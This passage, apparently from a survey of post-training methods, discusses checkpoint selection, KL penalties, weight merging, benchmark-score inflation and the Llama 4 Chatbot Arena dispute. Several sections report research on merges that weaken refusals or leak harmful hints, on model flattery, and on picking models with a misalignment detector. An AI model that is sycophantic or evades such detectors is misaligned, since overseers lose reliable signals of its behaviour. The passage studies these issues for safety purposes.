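The report does not define "best performing" in its account of these rounds, which matters because the team's own measures often disagreed. To find good training examples, the team scored them with the reward model and also prompted Llama 3 to rate them, using accuracy, instruction following, and tone or presentation as criteria for general English. The two methods had "high disagreement rates", and the team kept an example if either rated it highly. The team could keep examples that only one method favored, but choosing the best checkpoint requires deciding which measure to trust when two disagree.

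Meta also averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings at each of the reward model, SFT and DPO stages, rather than choosing a single model. It still had to choose which models to average, and the report does not list them.

The team made some decisions about tone and style before comparing any checkpoints. In early rounds, it found too many emojis and exclamation points in its training data, much of which was model-generated, and used simple rules to filter or edit them. It also thought the tone was too apologetic, so it looked for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and adjusted how often they appeared. In later rounds, the team instructed the model that generated the answers to use a particular tone, style and format. These are matters of taste, since some users like emojis and how often an assistant should apologize depends partly on culture. The report doesn't state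 how many apologies the team considered right.

Benchmark results could change how a team applied such preferences. For some of Llama 3's coding data, earlier versions of the model judged each answer on correctness and style, and at first the team kept only answers that passed on both. This removed too many answers to hard problems, which lowered benchmark scores. The team then revised some of the hardest examples until they passed.

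### InstructGPT: people made the final choice

OpenAI relied more on human raters for the final choice of InstructGPT (2022). It chose a supervised model by reward score, even though prediction loss was worsening, but used that model mainly as a baseline. PPO started from a separate model, trained for only two passes on the human-written answers, with some pretraining text mixed in.

Ouyang and colleagues had people rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, models trained with different values of β. Ratings were poor at 0 and 2 and best at around 0.01 to 0.02, and the team used 0.02. Few published recipes choose β from human ratings of the resulting answers. Anthropic's team, unlike Ouyang's, suspected that it could do without a penalty, and its own was already much smaller. However, the two teams used different models and reward scales.

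Every PPO run lasted 256,000 episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one answer. The team had found no benefit from training the smallest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, for longer. When the team doubled that model's training, its scores on two reading-comprehension tests fell slightly below those of the original GPT-3. These experiments helped set the stopping point for the 175-billion-parameter model, though the team left open whether larger models would behave differently.

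OpenAI compared runs with different learning rates and picked the checkpoints with the highest human ratings as its final models. At 175 billion parameters, it could afford to try only two learning rates. Splitting each batch of training data into groups of 32 gave slightly better results than groups of 64, but the final models used 64 because that made better use of the hardware.

The team's instructions to labelers also changed during the project. Labelers put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, which Ouyang and colleagues say they really cared about. In one published sample, InstructGPT is asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and it suggests switching bar codes and befriending an employee. Ouyang and colleagues attribute answers like this to having put helpfulness first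 in the training data. Choosing among checkpoints under the new instructions could help only if some of them had learned to refuse.

### Open recipes and unseen tests

When developers publish checkpoints from several training stages, outsiders can see what each stage changed. *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute's report on an earlier set of open models, lists separate downloads for the SFT, DPO and final reinforcement learning versions of models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Anyone can ask all three versions the same question and see, for example, at which stage the model began refusing to answer. But these are the versions the team kept at each stage, so they do not show which checkpoints it rejected.

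The institute also holds some tests back during development. A team that repeatedly uses a benchmark to choose between models can end up with one whose score overstates how well it serves users. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* therefore also evaluates its chat models on a set of unseen tests from Tülu 3, excluding the coding tasks.

*Olmo 3* likewise uses one test of precise instruction following, IFEval, during development and reserves another, IFBench, as an unseen test. When the team extended reinforcement learning of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from 750 steps to 2,300, the IFEval score rose from 89.0 to 93.8 and the IFBench score from 47.6 to 68.1. The larger gain on IFBench is good evidence that the model had not merely adapted to IFEval. However, some training instructions came from IFBench's companion training set, so the unseen test was still fairly close to the training data.

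Staff impressions influenced several stages. For the reasoning models, the team asked candidates the same set of "vibe-test" questions at both the SFT and DPO stages. For the chat models, it started reinforcement learning from two DPO candidates, one with the best average benchmark score and one that scored slightly lower but did better in the vibe test. Ranking by average score alone would have eliminated the second. The team also used between 10% and 20% of its computing budget on evaluation while developing the recipe for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

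Testers preferred the DPO model with the length limit because its answers were shorter. It also improved more steadily during reinforcement learning than a higher-scoring DPO model without the limit, which tended to become unstable sooner. The team suspects that a concise model makes better use of the fixed number of tokens it may write during this training.

### Training without a KL penalty

The Allen Institute trained the 32-billion-parameter chat model in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* with a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.1, but dropped the penalty for the reinforcement learning in *Olmo 3*, published later in 2025. The team calls this common practice, citing sources including DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, and the report on the model GLM-4.5. It says removing the penalty gave the model more freedom without destabilizing training.

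The benchmark results support its report of no overoptimization for most skills, but less clearly for conversation. These are the scores of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after each stage:

| Test | SFT | DPO | 750 steps of reinforcement learning | 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
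| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

By the end, reinforcement learning had erased the entire gain in chat from DPO. AlpacaEval is one of the noisier tests, but repeated runs typically vary by only about 1.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 9.5-point drop. A language model assigns the score, and users might disagree with it. Still, a developer who cared mainly about conversation could reasonably have released the DPO model instead. These scores cannot show whether a KL penalty would have prevented the decline.

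The team's other experiments suggest that the mix of training tasks has some of the same effect as a KL penalty. When it trained a model only on following precise instructions, scores on that skill rose while AlpacaEval scores fell. Adding mathematics, code and general chat kept both high. The team credits Qwen3 32B, the language model that judged chat answers during training, because its scores still rewarded well-formed conversation. A KL penalty uses the reference policy to pull the model back toward its earlier style. In this run, the judge's scores did much of this instead, so the answers it scored highly helped determine how the assistant talks.

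The training algorithm also still limited how much each update could change the probability of a token, although many small updates can add up.

### Comparing the settings

The published recipes differ in how strongly they penalize change, when they stop and what they use to choose:

| Model and method | β | When training stopped | How the team chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, PPO | 0.02 | After 256,000 episodes | Human ratings |
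| Llama 2-Chat, PPO | 0.01 or 0.005, depending on size | After 200 to 400 iterations, using held-out prompts | Latest reward models, with human validation of major versions |
| Llama 3, DPO | 0.1 | After six rounds of SFT and DPO | "Best performing" checkpoints to generate answers; averaging at each stage |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, reinforcement learning | None | After 750 steps, later extended to 2,300, when computing power ran out | Benchmarks and vibe tests for the earlier SFT and DPO stages |
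| Olmo 3 Instruct, reinforcement learning | None | At a checkpoint chosen from the run | Average benchmark score, answer length and vibe test |

The β values do not show which model was most tightly constrained, because reward scales and methods differ. For PPO, Meta rescaled its rewards, whereas OpenAI only shifted its scores so that answers written by labelers averaged zero. In DPO, β converts changes in probability into a predicted preference. At β = 0.1, a predicted preference of 73% for one answer over another means that the ratio of their probabilities is about 22,000 times what it was under the reference policy. Llama 3's β is 10 times that of the smaller Llama 2 models, but Llama 3 did not necessarily stay 10 times closer to its starting point. KL divergence measured on the same prompts would be a better basis for comparison.

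### What the reports leave out

"Best performing" can mean a high reward score, a high benchmark average or a good impression in conversation, and these criteria often favor different candidates. Meta does not define the term in its account of Llama 3, even though the checkpoints it described this way generated much of the next round's training data. The Llama 2 team first narrowed the candidates using its latest reward models, but we don't know how it weighed safety against helpfulness when one variant was safer and another more helpful. *Olmo 3* is more specific about its chat model. It explains how the team broke ties and acknowledges that the team gave up some benchmark performance for usability.

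The reports also give little information about who made the decisions. InstructGPT's labelers provided the ratings, but OpenAI's researchers chose the labelers, wrote their instructions and decided which models to show them. Meta's "qualitative analysis" could have been anything from one engineer's personal taste to a systematic review. The Allen Institute says its internal testers almost always preferred the shorter model, but not how many testers there were or whether they resembled the model's eventual users. Knowing this would help readers judge whether a preference for brevity, or a dislike of apologies, was widely shared.

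Rejected candidates are the hardest to learn about. Meta's account of Llama 2 doesn't say how many variants Meta compared in each round or how close the runners-up came. If a runner-up had nearly the same reward score as the selected model but refused half as often, the choice was mainly about refusals, and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone at Meta saw it that way.

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) shows that developers can publish the alternatives they considered. It identifies the checkpoint the team would have released without merging and compares it with 22 merged versions on the benchmarks used to choose it. It also names the checkpoints that went into the merges and explains that the team did not consider merging a decisive improvement because the results showed a trade-off. This was a base model that had not yet been trained to act as an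 assistant, so the comparison covers capabilities but not how the model behaves toward users. A similar list for a chat model would also need sample answers or refusal rates.

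## Averaging and merging checkpoints instead of picking one

Instead of releasing a single checkpoint, a team can average each weight across several checkpoints and release the resulting model. Meta averaged models this way at each stage of Llama 3. The merged model is the same size as each original, so it takes no more compute to run, and it needs no further training. The team still has to choose which checkpoints to merge, how much each contributes and which test to judge the result by.

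### Why averaging can work

Neural networks are highly nonlinear, so it is surprising that averaging their weights can work. Suppose neuron 1 of a network responds to questions and neuron 2 to commands, while an otherwise identical network has the two roles swapped. The networks behave the same way, but in their average both neurons respond weakly to both questions and commands. Averaging networks trained separately from scratch usually fails because they differ in many ways like this.

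Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network stay much closer together. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) compared copies of Google's Gemma 7B that had been trained separately with reinforcement learning. The angle between their full sets of weights was close to 0 degrees, while the angle between the changes made by training was close to 90 degrees, so the models were still nearly the same even though each had changed in a different direction. Models on the straight line between the weights of two such models usually score at least as well as a weighted average of the two models' scores, a property called linear mode connectivity. Researchers have observed it often, but no theory fully explains it.

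### A dial for how much training to keep

The simplest merge combines a trained model with the model it started from:

$$\theta = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{\text{trained}}$$

The interpolated model is the starting model at η = 0 and the trained model at η = 1. At η = 0.3, every weight keeps 30% of the change that training made to it.

The exact solution for the KL penalty shows what this dial does in an ideal case. Training at KL strength β shifts each answer's log-probability by its reward divided by β, plus a constant. Keeping a fraction η of every shift gives

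$$\pi_\eta \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1-\eta}\;\pi_\beta^{\,\eta} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\eta\, r}{\beta}\right)$$

which is the ideal policy for a KL strength of β/η. Setting η to 0.5 therefore has the same effect as doubling β. In the business-plan example, applying η = 0.5 to the policy trained at β = 1 cuts extreme flattery from 24.7% to 5.6%, exactly as training at β = 2 would. It removes 88% of the KL divergence and 73% of the gain in reward.

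*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea while the model is writing. At each step, it blends the two models' predictions for the next token in the chosen proportion, so a developer can try many KL strengths after a single training run. The blend is approximate because it adjusts one token at a time instead of whole answers, and it requires running both models. Interpolating the weights gives a similar result with one model, as long as small changes to the weights change its predictions roughly in proportion.

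Merging can reduce flaws that differ between runs, but not flaws that come from a shared reward model or shared instructions to raters. Suppose two trained models each give a good answer 74% of the time. One flaw appears in 25% of the first model's answers and 1% of the second's, and a different flaw appears in 1% of the first model's answers and 25% of the second's. Under the same approximation, their equal average gives good answers about 88% of the time and shows each flaw about 6% of the time. If both models had the same flaw in 25% of their answers, averaging would leave it at 25%.

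### Recovering skills lost in training

Feedback training can make a model worse at tasks it used to do well, a loss known as the alignment tax. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* using OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model they trained on the best of several sampled answers. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while scores on common-sense questions rose and then fell.

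The team compared several remedies, including early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights, training only a small set of added weights, and interpolation. All of them reduced reward somewhat in order to preserve other skills, but interpolation gave a better trade-off than nearly every alternative. On two of three benchmarks, it also beat mixing pretraining text back into training, even when there was four times as much of that text as RLHF data. By these measures, training longer and then lowering η is better than stopping early. One possible reason is that an interpolated model keeps part of what was learned over the whole run, including the later steps that early stopping skips.

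Lin and colleagues suggest that the two models rely on partly different features of the text, so their average is less likely to fail when one feature is misleading. They expected the benefit to be greatest in the early layers, which do work that most tasks share. Averaging only the first 8 of 26 layers improved both the reward and the other skills. They then gave each third of the network its own averaging ratio. On Zephyr-7B-β, a larger model trained with DPO, this raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3% and the reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9. On another 7-billion-parameter model, the win rate barely changed.

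One paper recommends an averaging ratio of 0.2. Its formula multiplies the trained weights by this ratio, so the merge would keep a fifth of what training changed. If the ratio multiplied the starting weights instead, the merge would keep four-fifths. Readers therefore need to know which weights a published ratio multiplies.

### Setting a trade-off after training

Developers who want an assistant to be both thorough and accurate usually combine two rewards before training, so they have to set the rewards' relative importance before seeing the result. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) instead train one model per reward and then average the models in different proportions. They try several mixtures on validation examples and keep the one that best matches what the user wants.

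For news summaries, one copy of LLaMA-7B was trained to write complete summaries and another to write factual ones. Mixtures of the two models' weights scored better on the two rewards than a straight line between the original models' scores. They also came close to models trained directly on combined rewards, which require a separate run for every combination. On a measure where lower is better, the mixtures scored 0.367 on news summaries, against 0.340 for direct training, and 1.176 on summaries of Reddit posts, against 1.186. The method also worked with four reward models for an assistant.

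Rame and colleagues argue that choosing the mixture after training makes the trade-off more transparent and takes some power away from engineers. The argument has merit, since a team can show people sample answers from five mixtures and ask which they prefer. But someone still chooses the reward models, and changing the mixture gives no direct control over a preference that none of them measures. The theory also assumes that users want a weighted sum of the rewards. A user who values completeness only when the facts are right does not fit that assumption, although in some experiments mixtures helped even when the target was not such a sum. Rame and colleagues also worry that letting people tune their own models could reinforce their biases, and suggest allowing it only within limits.

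### Averaging reward models and policies

Averaging can also improve the reward model. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from a shared pretrained network, varying the data order and settings such as the learning rate, and then averaged their weights. The result is a single model, so scoring an answer requires running only one model, whereas Coste and colleagues' ensembles require running every reward model on every answer. The averaged model should also be less affected by wrong labels, because each run memorizes different mistakes.

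In summarization experiments, a policy trained with the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model, as judged by a stand-in for human preferences. With 10 averaged reward models instead of 2 or 6, quality as measured by a separate reward model peaked higher and collapsed later. The gain is large, but a team using this method would still need to decide when to stop training.

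*WARP* applies averaging to the policy itself, in three steps:

1. During reinforcement learning, the KL penalty measures distance from a moving average of the policy's own recent weights instead of from the SFT model. The constraint loosens gradually as that average moves.
2. The team merges two or more policies from separate runs.
3. It interpolates the merge back toward the starting model, usually with η = 0.3, and can begin another round from there.

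The second step uses spherical interpolation, which, unlike a plain average, preserves the size of the change that training made. If two changes are equally large and at right angles, their average is only 71% as large as either one, and the average of five such changes is only 45% as large. A team that takes a plain average of independent runs is therefore also moving the model back toward its starting weights, perhaps unintentionally.

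On Gemma 7B, the ordinary method with a fixed reference policy stalled at a reward of −0.62 with β = 0.1 and at −0.46 with β = 0.01. Without a penalty, the KL divergence reached 200 nats after about 1,000 steps. The moving reference policy gave more reward at a given divergence, and merging and interpolating improved the trade-off further. Longer runs did better even at low divergence, because the team could choose a smaller η afterward. This supports training longer and then interpolating partway back toward the initial weights, though the gain was much smaller with one policy than with two.

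Ramé and colleagues measured these rewards with the same reward model they trained against, which was the largest they had, so they had no stronger model to check it. More reward per nat could therefore partly mean that the policy was exploiting that model's errors more efficiently. Other tests are somewhat reassuring. In side-by-side comparisons with the open model Mixtral, where a slight preference counts as 0.5 and a strong one as 1.5, the merged model averaged 0.18 after three rounds, compared with 0.08 for Google's released Gemma 7B 1.1. On grade-school mathematics problems, it scored 66.8, compared with 55.6 for the released model. Two further rounds did not improve its results in the side-by-side comparisons.

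The evidence on averaging checkpoints from a single run is mixed. In *WARP*, averaging four checkpoints from steps 6,000 to 9,000 did not help, probably because they were too similar. But in *GTR-Turbo* (2025), which trained a vision-language model to play a number game, merging all the earlier checkpoints of a run produced a stronger and steadier model than the current checkpoint. *GTR-Turbo* used the merged model as a teacher for further training.

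### Merging between rounds of DPO

In repeated DPO, each round usually takes the previous round's model as its reference policy, so errors can build up. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, use a merge of all the models so far as the next reference policy. They ran three rounds with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and reversed 10% of the preference labels at random. GPT-4.1-nano then compared each model's answers with those of the SFT model:

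| Reference policy for the next round | Win rate, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| Simple average of models so far | 56.8% | 62.4% | 63.7% |
| Average with learned weights | 56.8% | 62.9% | 68.4% |

Ordinary DPO's drop in round 3 could be due to chance, since the test used about 1,000 prompts. But its win rate fell more on prompts from a different dataset, from 57.4% to 51.1%. Wrong labels seem to be an important cause, because ordinary DPO kept improving through all three rounds when the labels were clean. Merging also helped with clean labels, raising the final win rate from 63.9% to 70.8%. When half the labels were wrong, neither method did much better than the SFT model.

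The procedure learns how much weight to give each past model from the preference data. On its own, it put nearly all the weight on one checkpoint, which amounts to picking one, and the final win rate was 63.0%. Fu and Xue therefore added a term that spreads the weight out, and chose its strength using the win rates they report. The reward model that provides their "gold" scores also labeled the training pairs for later rounds, so those scores are not independent evidence. The merge serves only as a reference policy, so a team would still release the last round's checkpoint.

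### Merging in released models

Developers have used merging in released models for several years. Google's Gemma 2 report (2024) describes averaging models trained with different settings, and its Gemma 3 report (2025) lists improved versions of WARM and WARP among the training methods. For Command A (2025), Cohere trained separate expert models for areas such as code and safety, merged them, and then trained the merged model further on preferences. One of the Olmo 3 candidates described earlier was a weighted merge of two SFT checkpoints.

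Several reports from 2026 describe merging checkpoints at the end of pretraining. The base model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is an average of the last six checkpoints, taken about 1.6 billion tokens apart, with more weight on later ones. The team reports that such merges consistently beat every individual checkpoint in the window. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), from Nvidia, reports less consistent gains. Its team merged checkpoints over three different windows and kept the best merge at each point in training. This added 2 to 4 points while the learning rate was constant, but almost nothing by the end, after the learning rate had come down. The team still chose a merge as the base model for post-training. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* reports small gains in German from some merges, but its team kept a single checkpoint.

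These merges combine nearby checkpoints from one run, which probably behaved much alike. Merging assistants trained for different purposes can change behavior far more, and small details of the merge recipe may matter. In the agent's trials in *VibeTraining-Bench*, a small change in the merge ratio more than halved the number of tasks solved, though some of that drop could be luck.

Technical checks can confirm that a merge was done correctly, but they don't show how the merged model behaves. A model that passes them all could still be ruder than both parents. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which covers a model for office work, compares the internal layouts of the two parents before averaging and abandons the merge if they do not clearly match. Afterward, it recomputes a sample of the weights and requires them to match the saved file exactly.

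Testing the parent checkpoints doesn't reliably predict how their merge will behave. In the business-plan example, the halfway merge gives extreme flattery 5.6% of the time, while the average of its parents' rates is about 13%. Other merges can be worse than their parents' average, and a real network may not follow the formula. Developers therefore have to rerun safety tests on the merged model at every ratio they are seriously considering.

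### Does safety behavior survive merging?

Although merging can damage safety, the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes work in which it restored safety behavior that later fine-tuning had weakened. Developers can also deliberately train a model to show an unwanted bias, compute how its weights changed, and subtract that change from another model. This method requires someone to decide what counts as an unwanted bias.

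Interpolating back toward a base model, by contrast, can undo safety training along with the other effects of post-training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tests this with nine merge ratios on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, became less safe as the base model's share grew, and settled near the base model's level of roughly 43% to 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed, staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen. The paper argues that the merged model adds no new risk because it is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. The flat knowledge scores support part of this argument, but they measure what a model knows, not whether it will help someone use that knowledge. The base model is also a low standard for an assistant expected to refuse harmful requests.

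Merging may preserve one safety skill but not another. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) describes training one copy of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to recognize harmful prompts and another to refuse them, then merging the two by four common methods. The merged models still refused harmful prompts in every case, but they largely lost the ability to classify them. Training for refusal had changed the weights of each layer four to five times as much as training for classification, so it dominated the merge even though the two models had equal shares. A developer who tested only refusals of harmful prompts would have missed the loss. The paper also cites earlier work in which adding one misaligned model to a merge made the result less safe, even though the other models were aligned.

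Automatic toxicity scores can miss safety failures in merged models. *AlignMerge* (2025) reports that simple merges sometimes refused a harmful request but then described at length what people typically do in such situations, or leaked technical hints. These answers often scored too low to be flagged. The paper's own method limits how far a merge can move from a model chosen as the safety expert, and its merges stayed closer to that model's behavior. Part of the evidence comes from the same alignment measure that the method uses as a constraint, so independent ratings would be more convincing. The method also assumes that the safety expert refuses the right requests, so if that model refuses too much, the merge probably will too.

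## How selecting on test scores misleads

Each merge ratio a team tests adds another candidate model. Picking the highest scorer is a form of optimization, even though it changes no weights. It is best-of-n applied to whole models instead of answers, and the top score partly reflects luck.

### Ten equally good checkpoints

Suppose a team has ten checkpoints that would each get 70% of all possible questions right, and tests them on 500 questions. Each score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/500}$, or about 2 percentage points. If the checkpoints' errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will be, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the true value. The winner therefore scores about 73%, although it is no better than the other nine. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions where the bidder who most overestimates the prize's value tends to win.

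Checkpoints from one run show a smaller effect because they take the same test and mostly get the same questions right. If the test happens to be easy, all ten scores rise together, which helps none of them win. Only luck that the checkpoints don't share can decide the winner. For $k$ equally good candidates, the expected inflation is

$$\sigma\,\sqrt{1-\rho}\;E_k$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard error of one score, $\rho$ is the correlation between two checkpoints' scores, and $E_k$ is the average maximum of $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. If any two checkpoints get the same result on 90% of the questions, $\rho$ is 0.76 and the inflation is about half as large:

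| Equally good candidates | Inflation with independent errors | Inflation with 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 2.4 points | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 3.2 points | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 5.1 points | 2.5 points |

When the checkpoints are equally good, choosing the one with the highest score does harm only if someone believes that score. More often they differ a little, and regressional Goodhart applies to choosing among models as it does to choosing among answers. If true accuracy varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the errors in their scores are independent, the winner of ten beats the average by about 3.5 points on the test but by only 0.7 points in true accuracy.

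Selecting on safety tests can produce a larger proportional error because failures are rare. Suppose ten checkpoints each give a harmful answer to 1% of risky prompts, and the team tests each checkpoint on 1,000 of them. If errors are independent, the checkpoint with the fewest failures will show about 5.5 on average instead of the expected 10, so it will look nearly twice as safe as it is.

### How much sibling models differ

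The size of the effect depends on how alike the candidates are, which varies from skill to skill. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, compared five fine-tuned versions of the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The correlation between the versions' results was 0.94 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 0.40 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. If two models both answer 70% of questions correctly, they disagree on about one question in 40 when the correlation is 0.94 and about one in four when it is 0.40.

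Even changing the random seed can affect results, as it did for Coste and colleagues' five reward models. These findings concern math, knowledge and reward modeling, so they are only weak evidence of how much tone or willingness to refuse varies between neighboring checkpoints.

Many teams rank candidates by their unweighted average across benchmarks, which increases the noise. Every benchmark counts equally regardless of size, so the smallest can contribute most of the error. In Yang and Chen's example, GSM8K had about 9% of the questions but accounted for 91% of the variance in the average. The correlation between the versions was 0.90 with all questions pooled, but only 0.46 for the average score. A team that assumed 0.90 would underestimate the inflation from selection by more than half. The correlation also depends on what is treated as random. When Yang and Chen resampled whole MMLU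 subjects instead of single questions, the correlation for the average score rose to 0.92.

One unusual candidate can also raise the chance of a lucky top score more than the average correlation suggests. If nine checkpoints are nearly identical and the tenth comes from a different recipe, the average correlation is high, but the tenth still has a separate chance of scoring highest by luck. Yang and Chen therefore base their correction on the lowest correlation between any two candidates. In their illustrative scenarios, the best of 27 related variants needs as large a lead as the best of between 5 and 19 independent ones.

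### How large the effect is on real benchmarks

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the top scores on public leaderboards are inflated. They drew random samples of each benchmark's tasks, ranked the models again on each sample, and measured how far the top model's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then rescaled the result to allow for the smaller samples.

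On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software engineering tasks, two models tied for first place among 173 with a score of 79.2%. The researchers estimate that this score was 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score in 2025 were smaller than that. The test could not reliably rank the 13 models in the leading group. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

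The team checked its method by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The error in the top-ranked model's score averaged 2.4 points before correction and 0.7 after. Half a benchmark is noisier than a whole one, so 2.4 points overstates the usual error on a full benchmark.

The models on these leaderboards come from many developers and probably differ more than one team's final candidates do. Yet when Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighboring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, they found that 391 of the leads lacked statistical support even without any hidden selection.

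### What a team can do about it

The most direct remedy is to score the winner again on questions that played no part in the choice. Its luck on the first test doesn't carry over, so the second score is a fair estimate. Kaggle, a machine learning competition site, works this way. Entrants see their scores on a public part of the test, and the site reveals scores on a private part at the end. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports one competitor's results. The entry with the best private score, 0.860, had scored only 0.844 in public, while the leaders in public scored between 0.852 and 0.856. Selecting by public score would have ruled it out. However, 0.860 was also the best of many private scores, so it too may partly reflect luck.

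Adding questions reduces the inflation, but halving it takes four times as many. Xu and colleagues give a rule for planning test size. For the ten equal checkpoints, keeping the inflation below 1 point takes about 5,000 questions if errors are independent, or about 1,200 with 90% agreement.

A paired comparison, which looks at how two checkpoints did on each question, can measure the gap between them more precisely without adding questions. Suppose checkpoint A beats checkpoint B by 2 points on 500 questions. If we treat the two scores as unrelated, the gap has a standard error of 2.9 points. But if the checkpoints disagree on only 50 questions, of which A gets 30 right and B gets 20, the standard error is 1.4 points. The gap could still easily be luck, since 50 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about one time in five. If A was also chosen as the best of ten candidates,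 its lead is even weaker evidence that it is better than B.

Testing fewer candidates only slightly reduces the inflation in the selected checkpoint's score. If the errors are independent, going from ten candidates to five lowers it from 3.2 points to 2.4, and the team may throw away a good checkpoint.

If the leading candidates' scores are too close to show which is better, picking the top scorer leaves the choice partly to chance. The team could instead choose among them by how they behave, with little measurable loss in performance. The Olmo 3 Instruct team did something close to this with its vibe test. This choice is openly a judgment about behavior, whereas an outsider would see no reason to question releasing the top scorer.

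### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Outsiders cannot correct a winning score if they don't know how many candidates competed. Singh and colleagues made this complaint about the voting site Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They found that a handful of companies had privately tested several variants there and could publish only the score they liked. By their count, Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. The count is approximate because they identified most models' makers by asking the models. Eight of the 13 researchers were affiliated with Cohere, a competitor of Meta, or with Cohere's non-profit research lab, according to *Tech firms are gaming the most popular ranking of AI models* (Hemmadi, 2025).

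The leaderboard's operators disputed how much this mattered. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that they published their testing policy in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. It also says that Cohere itself had tested nine pre-release models since January 2025. Singh and colleagues had simulated a gain of around 100 points from private testing, and the operators replied that this figure depended on how much variation the simulation assumed. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes each, enough to raise an expected win rate from 50% to just under 52%.

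Luck alone could plausibly account for that estimate. After 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so the top-rated of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high. The operators add that this bias fades as new users vote. They also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, they would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had received 2,000 fresh votes, which serve as the second, unseen test.

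Singh and colleagues' larger figure also includes real differences between variants. The operators object to including these in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, because they say part of a benchmark's job is to help developers find their best model. A small experiment by Singh and colleagues suggests why it matters to separate real differences from noise. Two copies of the same checkpoint received scores 15 to 17 points apart, which the operators rightly call normal noise. Two variants of a larger model, both strong finalists on internal tests, scored 1097 and 1059. Their margins of error barely overlap, so some of that gap may be real.

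A variant can be better at winning votes without being the assistant most people would choose to use over time. Collecting new votes removes the effect of luck in the first result, but the new result still reflects the voters' tastes.

### The Llama 4 version that users could not download

When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, Maverick, the mid-sized one, ranked second on Chatbot Arena with a score of 1417. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that Meta disclosed in fine print that the ranked model was an "experimental chat version" optimized for conversation. Meta released a different version, which ranked 32nd when Chatbot Arena's operators tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), though the scores of many models in between were close.

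The site's operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's matchups. Its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emojis. When the site adjusted its ranking for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second to fifth. About a year after filtering excess emojis out of Llama 3's training data, Meta was advertising a score from a model that used them often. Neither preference is wrong, but the choice of test helped determine which one raised the published score.

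Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and that this one also performed well on the leaderboard. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained on test sets, and blamed the models' uneven quality on early technical problems at the services running them. Gabriel and Al-Dahle spoke about three weeks before Singh and colleagues published their count of 27 variants, so neither was responding to it. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model for human preference. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like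 me what to do*.

### Choosing by an alignment test instead of training on it

A developer can also choose among finished models by testing whether they are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intended. A March 2025 essay, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, argues that choosing by such a test does not carry the same danger as training on one, which optimizes the model against a score that may be flawed.

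In its example, a developer has a list of training ideas, of which 10% produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains a model from a random idea, discards it if it fails, and tries again until one passes, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the passing model is aligned:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%$$

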